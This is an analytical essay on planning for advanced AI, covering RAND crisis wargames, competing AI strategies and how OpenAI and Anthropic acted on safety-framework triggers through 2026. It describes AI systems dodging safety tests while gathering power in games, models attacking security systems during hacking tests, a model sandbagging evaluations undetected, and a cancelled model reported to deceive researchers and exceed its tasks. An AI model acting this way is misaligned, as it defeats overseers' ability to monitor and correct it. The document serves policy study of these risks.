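People who want different end states could start on the first two steps together, which makes backcasting a useful complement to robust decision making. Backcasting from several endpoints identifies steps that are useful whichever endpoint people prefer, and analysts can then use scenario discovery to look for futures in which those steps fail. Planners in other fields have tried similar combinations. Kok (2011) notes that people who explore possible futures and people who work back from desirable ones each see value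 in the other's approach, and that the backcasters have made most of the attempts to combine them.

The shared steps may also be the easy ones. Hiring testers doesn't settle whether to halt. A step that only one end state requires may also have the longest lead time. Supporters of a halt, for example, can't wait until everyone else wants an inspection system before they start building one. Groups that take only the steps they all accept will sometimes rule out an end state without deciding to.

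### Rehearsing a crisis

RAND used an exercise called "The Day After . . ." to study nuclear proliferation before adapting it to information warfare. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, RAND ran six evolving versions in the first half of 1995, about a conflict between Iran and the United States and its allies. The current series is about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Rich Girven of RAND reported that by October 2025 RAND had run it 52 times, each time with one of nine crisis scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has since reported hundreds of simulations.

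Each game lasts two hours, and its 10 to 16 players need no preparation. They usually play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, in a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead. The designers expect the government's AGI policy to develop through crises rather than mainly in advance, so they use the games to find out what officials would wish they had prepared. After some games, the players also work backwards from the disaster to ask what could have prevented it.

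*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same crisis exercise. In the scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, robots and infrastructure across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who launched it. A week later in the game, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading around the world and seizing factories.

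The players' first problem was that their best response depended on who had attacked.

| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do about China |
|---|---|
| China | Act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Bring China into a broad coalition |
| An AI that nobody controls | Work with China immediately to lock down networks |

A government can't easily mobilise against China and invite it to share control of a network emergency in the same week. The players therefore had to look, in the middle of the crisis, for no-regret measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications, isolating suspect data centres and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

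Players also found that many of the options they hoped to use did not exist. They wanted to switch off only the most dangerous systems, but they didn't know which systems those were or whether the government could make their owners cooperate. They had no quick way to analyse an unfamiliar AI, no backups for food, finance and health care, and no established private channel to China for this kind of emergency. In one run, players realised that the AI had probably compromised the telephones and networks they would need to coordinate a response.

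Smith and colleagues compiled a list of seven capabilities and five playbooks from these discussions. The list is good evidence of what people haven't thought about, but weaker evidence of what a government should buy. Like the US Army when it first drew up its modernisation plan, the players didn't have to fit their requests into a budget. The notetakers were also looking specifically for missing capabilities and playbooks. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33 of the 50 places in the four runs, and current or former officials filled the other 17. Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the scenario with some of the missing capabilities in place, which would help show which ones change the outcome.

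### The same gaps in other crises

Some needs recur across different scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of an exercise in which China launches a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. An American company then announces that it has already built AGI and asks the government for help. The players needed to know whether either claim was credible, and wanted the government to be able to check.

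Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, even if this meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. With better technical advice, officials could learn what the company had built, but probably not whether the advantage would last, so they would still need a response that didn't depend entirely on the answer.

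*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI was accidentally released and caused a pandemic, while governments and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. Participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, but disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. Early warning would help under either policy, so they could agree on it without settling that dispute.

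Exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France provide the clearest case for agreeing on triggers beforehand. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, and ministers who acted against its developer would have to admit their own mistake. Without a threshold for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was.

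In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable model for anyone to download, with few safeguards. The ministers lost whatever influence they had gained over the first developer. A plan consisting only of a threshold and an order to that developer would therefore have failed, even if the threshold had worked perfectly.

The European officials, the Two Moonshots players and the Singularis group in 2024 all wanted governments to have their own technical expertise. This conclusion is more convincing than if it came from a single exercise, because people reached it by starting from a desirable future as well as from several kinds of disaster. But RAND helped to organise all of these exercises and many participants were policy experts, so they may share some blind spots. Governments also may not be able to fill every gap themselves. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond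 the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, draw partly on five other exercises to examine where businesses and civil society could compensate for missing government action.

### Games in which rivals respond

Players in RAND's exercises mostly represent the same side. In Intelligence Rising, players instead run countries such as the United States and China, or AI developers such as Microsoft and Baidu, and each must respond to the others' moves. A planner can use a game like this to see whether rivals would accept a proposed agreement that seems sensible.

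In the AI Futures Project's games, a player also takes the role of the AI and draws its goals at random from a set that includes harmless and dangerous ones. In one game, an unusually worried and competent American government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, China was the worried and competent country, and the AIs won easily. China had little to offer an American government and a leading company that didn't share its fears, and the game began only about nine months before superintelligence. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly.

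Two games can't show how likely a pause is to succeed, since the second might have ended differently with a bolder China or an AI with other goals. But they do reveal an assumption about who proposes the pause, which a written plan could easily leave unstated. An agreement to pause may be feasible if the leading country proposes it and hopeless if the country in second place does.

The game with China contained two more surprises. The AI companies' safety tests mainly checked for blatant misconduct, which the AI avoided while it gathered power by other means. Missile strikes also destroyed many of the world's data centres, so each month of chip production in Taiwan made up a larger share of the remaining computing power. Anyone who had planned around the existing stock of chips would have had to start monitoring new production instead.

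### A fair test of preparation

None of these exercises shows that prepared officials would do better, because none compared similar groups with and without preparation. RAND could run that comparison fairly cheaply by randomly giving half the groups a set of pre-agreed thresholds and letting the rest improvise. Suppose 40 percent of the improvising groups settled on a response within an hour, and the thresholds raised this to 70 percent. About 42 runs of each kind would give researchers an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. This would take 84 two-hour games, and RAND has already run hundreds.

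The designers know who is responsible for the attack in each game, so they could change the culprit from run to run and count how often the players avoided doing something disastrous before they learned the truth. Speed alone would be a poor measure, since a group might quickly agree to confront China over an attack that a runaway AI had launched.

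## What published AI strategies fix and what they leave open

The officials in RAND's crisis games mostly had to improvise because they had no plan. Researchers, campaigners and think tanks have published several plans. Some choose a final arrangement for the world and work back from it, while others choose measures that should help however AI develops. We can compare them by asking what each plan fixes, what it leaves open, what would make its supporters change course, and in which futures it would fail. The plans are evidence of what strategists argue, but not of what works, because nobody has carried out any of them in full.

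### Starting from an endgame

In 2024, Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, made an unusually explicit case for choosing an end state first. It defines an "endgame" as existential security from AI, or at least enough safety to give humanity time to plan its future carefully. It compares choosing an endgame to a chess beginner learning one dependable arrangement of pieces to use in every game, instead of trying to memorise every opening trap. The comparison slightly overstates how dependable a chosen endgame would be, because chess players have tested the standard openings in many thousands of games and nobody has tested an AI endgame.

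The group considers three endgames without choosing between them.

| Endgame | How it would work | Futures in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Countries stop AI development beyond a set threshold | A capable country refuses, or better algorithms make small computers dangerous |
| Single AI authority | One well-controlled AI, or an agency equipped with one, stops everyone else from building dangerous systems | Its makers lose control of it, or build in a mistake that nobody can correct later |
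| Defensive acceleration | Governments and companies advance protective technology faster than dangerous technology | Attack stays easier than defence, or nobody can tell in advance which technology helps defenders |

Inspectors might enforce a moratorium for ten or twenty years by watching only large data centres. But if better algorithms keep reducing the computing power developers need, a permanent moratorium might eventually have to cover laptops and phones.

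Convergence Analysis requires an endgame to have an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. The lower end of that range leaves a risk that is hard to call negligible. If the yearly risk is constant and the expected time to failure is 300 years, the chance of failure in the first century is about 28 percent.

Its test for the AI authority is also flawed, because it would reject the authority if the first such AI is more likely to have dangerous goals than a moratorium is to succeed. If these chances are 40 and 30 percent, the authority fails the test even though it would work 60 percent of the time and the moratorium only 30 percent. Planners should compare the chance of dangerous goals with the chance that the moratorium fails, and then ask which failure would be worse. A failed moratorium might leave time to try something else, while an AI authority with dangerous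 goals probably wouldn't.

Convergence Analysis starts from the end state but doesn't want a single fixed plan. It says a theory of victory should hold up in all plausible scenarios, and will therefore probably be a set of conditionals, with different endgames for different circumstances. This is close to adaptive planning, but it is hard to learn which circumstances apply before the choice has to be made. A rule such as "if alignment is easy, build the AI authority" is sensible but may be hard to apply, because people may not find out how easy alignment is until they have built the system that a moratorium was supposed to prevent.

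*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, fixes much more. Countries would first pass laws to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. They would then build international institutions strong enough to keep rivalry from undoing those controls. Scientists would start working towards transformative AI under human control only after that. An official can easily check whether a proposed law fits this plan. But the plan needs national laws before the international system exists to protect them, and if AI can replace top AI researchers in 2027, legislators have very little time. The plan also fails if one country with enough chips and talent stays out.

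### Preparing for whatever course AI takes

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States aim to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever route progress takes, and to keep as many options as possible afterwards. It would neither try to win the race to AGI nor restrict the pace of progress. Instead, it would make the AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, so that rivals would have less reason to start a conflict. Frelinger and Mueller worry that countries will enter an all-out race if they believe the first to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

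Mueller had already examined how to prevent attacks on AI projects in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A country can protect its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or give its rivals reasons to prefer peace, such as a share in the technology. To retaliate, it must know who attacked, and it may not be able to identify who was behind a cyberattack or sabotage. Protection works regardless of who the attacker is. Players in RAND's robot exercise were looking for such an option when they couldn't tell whether they faced China or a runaway AI.

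Protection is less obviously useful if the danger comes from a country's own AI. Backup power and duplicate data centres would help a company survive sabotage but might make it harder to shut down a system that had escaped control. Rideout could also fail if the first AGI brought an overwhelming advantage, since the counters other countries had prepared might not work against it.

Frelinger and Mueller don't try to change the pace of AI, so they avoid a dispute that divides the other contributors to the 2025 volume. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long, murky period before AGI, when rivals can easily misjudge one another, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues that speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. People on both sides could support Rideout, but it won't help them decide whether to slow down.

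*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) complements Rideout by covering the period after someone has built advanced AI. Jackson expects frequent AI accidents for the reason the sociologist Charles Perrow gave for accidents in other complex technologies. When many parts interact quickly and with little slack, small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. He therefore argues that the country that gains most will be the one with the largest benefits after subtracting the damage. To illustrate, he imagines a runner-up that adopts AI later than the winner but suffers 5 percent less damage.

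The table puts invented numbers on his comparison. Both countries gain 100 a year from AI, and the winner starts three years earlier.

| Winner's yearly damage | Winner's yearly net gain | Runner-up's yearly net gain | When the runner-up pulls ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 81 | After 243 years |
| 95 | 5 | 9.75 | After about 6 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | From the start, if the winner's accidents don't reach it |

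A small advantage in resilience is decisive when AI's benefits barely outweigh the damage it does, but hardly matters when AI is mostly beneficial. The comparison also assumes the winner can't use its lead to keep the technology from everyone else. Jackson considers four futures between extinction and radical abundance and sets those two extremes aside. His case for resilience therefore covers a wide range of futures, but not the ones that worry many AI strategists most.

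His practical proposals require less sacrifice than a race would. Companies could limit how many orders an AI agent may place in an hour, power companies could keep manual controls, and data centre operators could develop ways to cut off one customer's misbehaving AI without shutting down everyone else's. Players in the robot exercise badly wanted that last option and didn't have it. Manual controls would still cost money to maintain, and limiting agents' orders would slow them down somewhat.

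The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favour resilience, but they expect a much slower transformation. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* contrasts their expectation of gradual, year-on-year improvement with the *AI 2027* group's expectation that AI will transform the world within a decade. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions were wrong. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands because they consider this brittle and think it concentrates power. Their approach would cope well with a series of recoverable accidents but badly with a single accident that left nobody able to recover.

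### Separating the useful from the merely popular

Sarma and colleagues divide policies by how much their value depends on when advanced AI arrives. Technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination are worth having whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if it comes soon, while waiting to see how workers fare makes sense mainly if it comes late. RAND similarly asks on its *Planning and Preparedness* page which "no regret" investments would benefit society whether or not a new risk appears.

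Sorting policies by whether they work across timelines is useful, but a policy can be robust to timing and still depend on other uncertain assumptions. Sarma and colleagues vary the timeline but keep the goal of American leadership fixed, and they recommend continuous support for American AI research and computing infrastructure regardless of timelines. That is sensible if a strong American position makes the world safer. If it provokes a race or makes a treaty harder to reach, the policy is harmful on both short and long timelines.

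They also warn against overpreparing. The possible harm from being unprepared for AI is so large that it could justify almost any safety measure, while the losses from excessive caution, such as research that nobody pursues, are hard to see. They recommend different timing for security and economic policy. Governments should set security measures before companies release AI systems, based on what the systems can demonstrably do, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Governments can wait for measurable changes in jobs and wages before adjusting economic policy, but they should prepare the adjustments in advance because better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to set up.

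Sarma and colleagues want clear triggers for reassessing a strategy but caution against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They conclude that thresholds are hard to choose in advance and that the right response depends on the context. This history is weak evidence against automatic responses, though, because governments hadn't generally promised to do anything when AI passed those exams. A trigger that only starts a discussion is also riskier when there is little warning. If a government has six months to act and its response takes five, it can spend only one month on reassessment.

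Kolt and colleagues find that major AI rules already contain ways to adapt. They compare an American risk framework that officials promise to review regularly, interim Chinese rules, a 2023 American executive order, and the EU's AI Act, parts of which regulators can amend without rewriting the law. None of these mechanisms specifies what information should lead to a change. Kolt and colleagues don't necessarily see this as a defect, because detailed rules can't anticipate everything. But without that detail, outsiders can't tell whether regulators have missed a signal, and rules can change for reasons unrelated to AI. President Trump revoked the executive order on returning to office in January 2025.

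### Plans that wait for the right conditions

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, recommends in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* that governments continue their present policies in the near term while preparing to abandon them, because he thinks an immediate reversal would be unrealistic. But no competitor can be confident about how far AI will advance, what weapons its rivals will develop or who would win a war, and he expects this uncertainty to increasingly push governments to look for an alternative. They could then switch to large defensive forces that each side can verify. AI would help design and build the new systems and negotiate the details, so the switch could be quick if researchers had already worked out the plans.

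Drexler describes a fairly definite end state, in which great powers keep their independence behind strong defences, but he sets no date for reaching it. He wants the switch to come late but before a crisis, and he gives no trigger for it. Two governments could easily disagree about whether that moment had arrived. A government that expected to win soon would want to wait, and Drexler warns that its rival might then see a reason to attack first.

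Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made the conditions more explicit in 2025 by grading plans according to political will. If there were enough will for a strong international agreement, countries could slow down for perhaps ten years and invest heavily in safety. If only the American government acted, it might secure one to three years. A company acting alone could use a lead of several months to work on safety. At the next level down, the company doesn't take the problem seriously, and 10 to 30 concerned employees do what they can with a small share of its computing power.

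This comes closer than most strategies to the set of conditionals Convergence Analysis asked for. The plan changes with the resources available to reduce the danger, rather than with the size of the danger, so it is practical for people who can't choose how much support they have. Support can also change quickly. After a serious accident, a group that had prepared only for the lowest level of support might suddenly have a president's attention but no treaty text to offer.

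*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) fixes two conditions instead of a final arrangement. People must keep meaningful control over their future as they live alongside AI, and rival powers must have a security system stable enough to make this possible. Yuan (2026), in an article of the same title for a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, highlights the paper's claim that neither the United States nor China wants to lose the ability to decide its own course. The centre translated the work for Chinese readers, which is mild evidence that the goal makes sense on both sides, although the translators don't endorse it. Each government could also accept the goal and still believe that its own lead in AI was the best way to protect it.

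The table compares the more specific strategies.

| Strategy | Fixed | Left open | What would change it | Futures it handles badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence Analysis | Existential security | Which endgame provides it | Facts such as how hard alignment is | The facts arrive too late |
| *A Narrow Path* | No superintelligence for 20 years | What people later do with AI | Completion of each phase | A capable country stays out |
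| Greenblatt | Reducing the risk of AI takeover | How much slowing down is possible | Political will | Support appears before anyone has a proposal ready |
| Drexler | Present policy for now, and preparation for a switch | The date of the switch | Growing strategic pressure | One side expects to win |
| Frelinger and Mueller | Avoiding strategic disaster | The route to AGI | Little, since it is meant for any route | A country's own AI is the danger |
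| Jackson | Limiting damage from AI accidents | How beneficial AI turns out to be | The scale of the damage | Extinction, or benefits that dwarf the damage |
| Sarma and colleagues | American leadership, and the ability to test and track AI | Policies that depend on timing | Changes in AI abilities or their effects | Advanced AI arrives before the preparations mature |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Resilience | Which forecast is right | Evidence about actual harms | The first disaster is unrecoverable |

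Strategists who leave the endpoint open still fix a lot, often political judgements such as the value of American leadership or the impossibility of reversing course today. They are mostly vague about what would change the plan. "Growing strategic pressure" would fail at least two of the Dutch tests for a signpost, because nobody has said how to measure it or who would act on it. Greenblatt's criterion, political will, can be observed more easily, since a signed treaty is obvious, but people would need to start preparing well before the signing.

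### Should strategists bet on one endgame?

Convergence Analysis warns that people working against one AI threat may accidentally undermine work against another, and that groups may be pursuing incompatible endgames without realising it. It would first look for steps that help several endgames, such as raising public awareness and strengthening institutions that govern AI. It suggests that if there are few such steps, strategists might do better to commit fully to one endgame or a small compatible group.

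A supporter of the single AI authority went further in a reply to the group. He argued that many steps towards defensive acceleration harm the prospects of such an authority, and he wanted people to stop pursuing defensive acceleration until technology shifts substantially in favour of defence. The two approaches might conflict because spreading powerful AI to many defenders makes it harder for one authority to control the technology, so a foundation that funded both would be paying one group to undo some of the other's work.

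Opponents of a bet worry more about being unable to correct it. Convergence Analysis acknowledges that an AI authority could make its designers' mistakes permanent. Drexler argues that trying to defeat rivals makes sense only for a country confident of winning, and that deep uncertainty rules out such confidence until late in the race, and perhaps throughout it.

Shortly after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, for example, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its temporary superiority to insist on disarmament everywhere except among its close military allies. He thought this might take one or two short wars. Albert Einstein called the idea preventive war and rejected it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, so the opportunity lasted only four years. Nobody knows whether Russell's plan would have worked, but its appeal depended on acting before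 the monopoly ended, which would have left little time to find out if he was wrong about the wars being short.

Comparison with the early nuclear age also supports committing sooner. An essay introduced on RAND's *Research and Commentary* page argues that nuclear strategists had time to adapt and that AGI strategists won't. The United States and its rivals may therefore need to build parts of a new security system in advance. People who accept this can still disagree about the endgame, but they can't put off every commitment until they agree.

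Much of this dispute depends on who is committing to a strategy and whether they can reverse it. A campaign group that works only for a moratorium can change its mind next year, and specialising probably makes it more effective. A government that hands enforcement to an AI may never be able to take it back. It therefore makes sense for researchers and campaigners to specialise early, and for governments to demand much stronger evidence before an irreversible step. This doesn't help a funder choose between conflicting groups, but the funder could ask each group which of its activities would harm the others' plans, and fund the rest first.

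Some endgames are also more compatible than their supporters suggest. Convergence Analysis thinks defensive acceleration may work better as a complement to a moratorium than on its own. During a moratorium, developers could improve defences without keeping up with ever stronger attacks. The moratorium would have to permit the AI this work requires, so its supporters would need to settle the threshold before combining the two.

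### What strategists took from planning under deep uncertainty

Several of these strategies resemble robust decision making or adaptive pathways, but their authors often didn't start from those methods. The clearest borrowing is in work outside the table. Lempert, who helped develop robust decision making, also helped lead the 2024 backcasting workshop on AI. Sytsma applied robust decision making to automation policy, and Reddel recommended it by name for AI governance.

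Among the strategists discussed here, Kolt and colleagues borrow most openly from other fields. They describe AI regulation as a problem of deep uncertainty and take their principles of adaptive management from climate policy and environmental governance. Sarma and colleagues mention assumption-based planning once, as a method that could supplement existing AI forecasts. Their chapter on strategy cites no work on robust decision making or adaptive pathways, even though RAND published the chapter and developed robust decision making.

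Other strategists draw on different sources. Frelinger and Mueller take inspiration from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Jackson relies on civil defence, American preparations for terrorism after 2001, and Perrow's theory of accidents. Drexler uses the term "deep uncertainty" and recommends contingency plans, but cites no literature on the subject. A strategist who works at RAND or recommends flexibility has therefore not necessarily adopted RAND's methods.

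Convergence Analysis borrowed from scenario planning, a related tradition. Its review of earlier AI studies includes one in which Hua and Belfield examined whether EU competition law would remain enforceable as AI develops. Their five factors allowed 486 combinations, too many to discuss individually, so they considered one factor at a time. This approach can miss dangerous combinations like the one in the Californian water plan.

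Kilian and colleagues considered 14 factors with more than 15 million possible combinations. They surveyed experts and used a computer to reduce these to four scenarios that reflected clusters of opinion. Four scenarios are few enough to discuss, but they can leave out a future that few experts expect. An analyst using robust decision making would instead look for the combinations in which a particular strategy fails. For Jackson's strategy, the analyst could vary the winner's head start, the damage that spreads between countries and the cost of resilience to find when the more careful runner-up never catches up.

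## Whether AI companies and governments have acted on their triggers

Most strategists are vague about what would change their plans, but several AI companies have put it in writing. Their safety frameworks contain if-then commitments, promises to take a named protective step if an AI system reaches a named capability. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. The promises had little effect for more than a year because neither company found a model capable enough to need the stronger safeguards, but events have tested them repeatedly since May 2025.

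### How a company framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. OpenAI chose them with five tests, some of which resemble the Dutch tests for a signpost. For example, there must be a way to measure the ability, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to repair.

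The signposts are results from capability tests and expert assessments. Each ability has two triggers, High and Critical. The table shows them for cyberattacks.

| Trigger | What the model can do | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful flaws automatically | Stronger security, and safeguards before release or large-scale use inside the company |
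| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from a broad instruction | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |

Some triggers could come too late. An AI reaches OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in about four weeks and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the second condition a lagging indicator. If "several" means three, about three new generations would arrive before OpenAI could confirm that the condition had been met.

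A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends safeguards, the company's top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. So the company itself decides whether a halt is required, even though it would lose money from one.

### Six decisions

The table covers only decisions that became public. A company that missed a trigger and told nobody would not appear in it.

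| Date | Trigger | Response | Delay | What happened to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic can't rule out that a model would help people make weapons of mass destruction | Stronger safeguards | None, since they began on the day of release | Kept, after Anthropic had narrowed it |
| February 2026 | None | Anthropic drops its unilateral commitments to pause | Not applicable | Changed |
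| July 2026 | A legal deadline for high-risk AI systems in the EU | The EU moves the deadline | 12 or 16 months | Changed six days before it applied |
| August 2026 | OpenAI can't rule out a Critical cyber rating | Partial pause and new safeguards, then release | First restrictions within a day, release after 27 days | Kept only on a generous reading |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra falls short in alignment tests | OpenAI cancels the release | None, since it acted before the release | Kept, by OpenAI's own account |
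| November 2026 | Anthropic adopts a higher standard than it can yet meet | Training of the next model starts late | At least six weeks | No published trigger called for it |

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires AI Safety Level 3 safeguards when a model could substantially help someone with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these safeguards. Its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, said the company had not established that the model crossed the threshold but could no longer rule it out.

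Anthropic acted on an ambiguous signal, as adaptive planning requires, and it could act at once because it had already built the safeguards. It kept its rule, but about a week earlier it had made the rule easier to keep by removing theft by sophisticated insiders from the level 3 security standard.

The Next Web (2026) reports in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that critics cited Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Mengesha describes a related provision that lets Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without those safeguards. He thinks adaptive planning needs conditional, public rules like this one, but he points out that this rule only relaxes a commitment and does not improve the response to a disaster.

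In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. That is a weaker promise than a trigger because he doesn't say what evidence would change his mind.

### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped some work in its research clusters. It also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from the scores its attempts receive) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

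A different model then came close to the Critical trigger. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for a model called Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused only the internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, but the framework's wording was "halt further development".

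OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows that the pause was partial. On August 18 the largest planned training run was still on hold, but smaller runs continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on August 28. On September 1 the company confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient, and it released the model two days later.

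The framework may never have required OpenAI to halt development. The company confirmed the rating only on September 1, when it had already specified stronger safeguards, and the framework required it only to specify them, not to finish installing them. But on this reading, a company could keep developing a dangerous model for as long as the tests remained inconclusive. OpenAI had also treated uncertainty about the rating as sufficient reason to tighten security.

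The framework's vague standards make such disputes hard to settle. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had objected that even for the High level, it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough. A dispute over the High rules had already arisen in February 2026, when a watchdog complained that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The dispute was partly about whether the rule applied to every model rated High for cyberattacks or only to those that can also work alone for long periods.

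OpenAI had enough warning to prepare. It had treated models as High in cybersecurity since February, six months before Astra, and had left its framework's Critical standard unwritten since at least April 2025. The signpost worked, but much of the response wasn't ready, because OpenAI defined many of the new security requirements only in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then began rewriting the framework. An adaptive plan should change as its makers learn, but a company that rewrites a rule just as it starts to apply needs to show that the new version is at least as strict.

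The new safeguards coincided with better behaviour. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. When OpenAI told it to perform badly in an evaluation on purpose, it could do so without detection. A model that did this unprompted might never set off a trigger based on test scores. OpenAI's framework has evaluators assume a cautious upper limit on a model's abilities, but only when they suspect that the model is hiding them.

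### Restraint at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI showed more restraint with its next model. On September 28, it confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that the model was due in October and was meant to do more complex tasks with less help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

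This is some of the best evidence that OpenAI's iterative deployment is more than a label for its commercial releases, because the company gave up a product it had planned to sell the following month. But the sacrifice was limited, since GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic's six-week delay is harder to judge. The company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, from November to January to improve alignment and protect the model from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic would have been working on other stages at that point in its normal cycle anyway. Outsiders would need to know the original schedule to answer that.

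Even if the delay is entirely real, it may not postpone the danger much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, though he thinks this is slightly too low. That is only 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks, because pretraining is one part of AI research and the rest continues. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both assessments could be right, since six weeks can greatly affect a company's competitive position without much changing when dangerous capabilities arrive.

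A rule that applies to every new model has a larger effect. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that if companies did this throughout takeoff, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. During each wait, researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, but they would still lose a little time. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they aren't independent.

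In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but in November it chose to delay. A company can be cautious without a binding rule, but its rivals and governments can't plan around caution they can't predict. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar complaint to Fortune (2026) about an earlier round of slowdowns. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

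### How late the news arrives

OpenAI has set short deadlines for responding to internal alarms. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that by November 2026, OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

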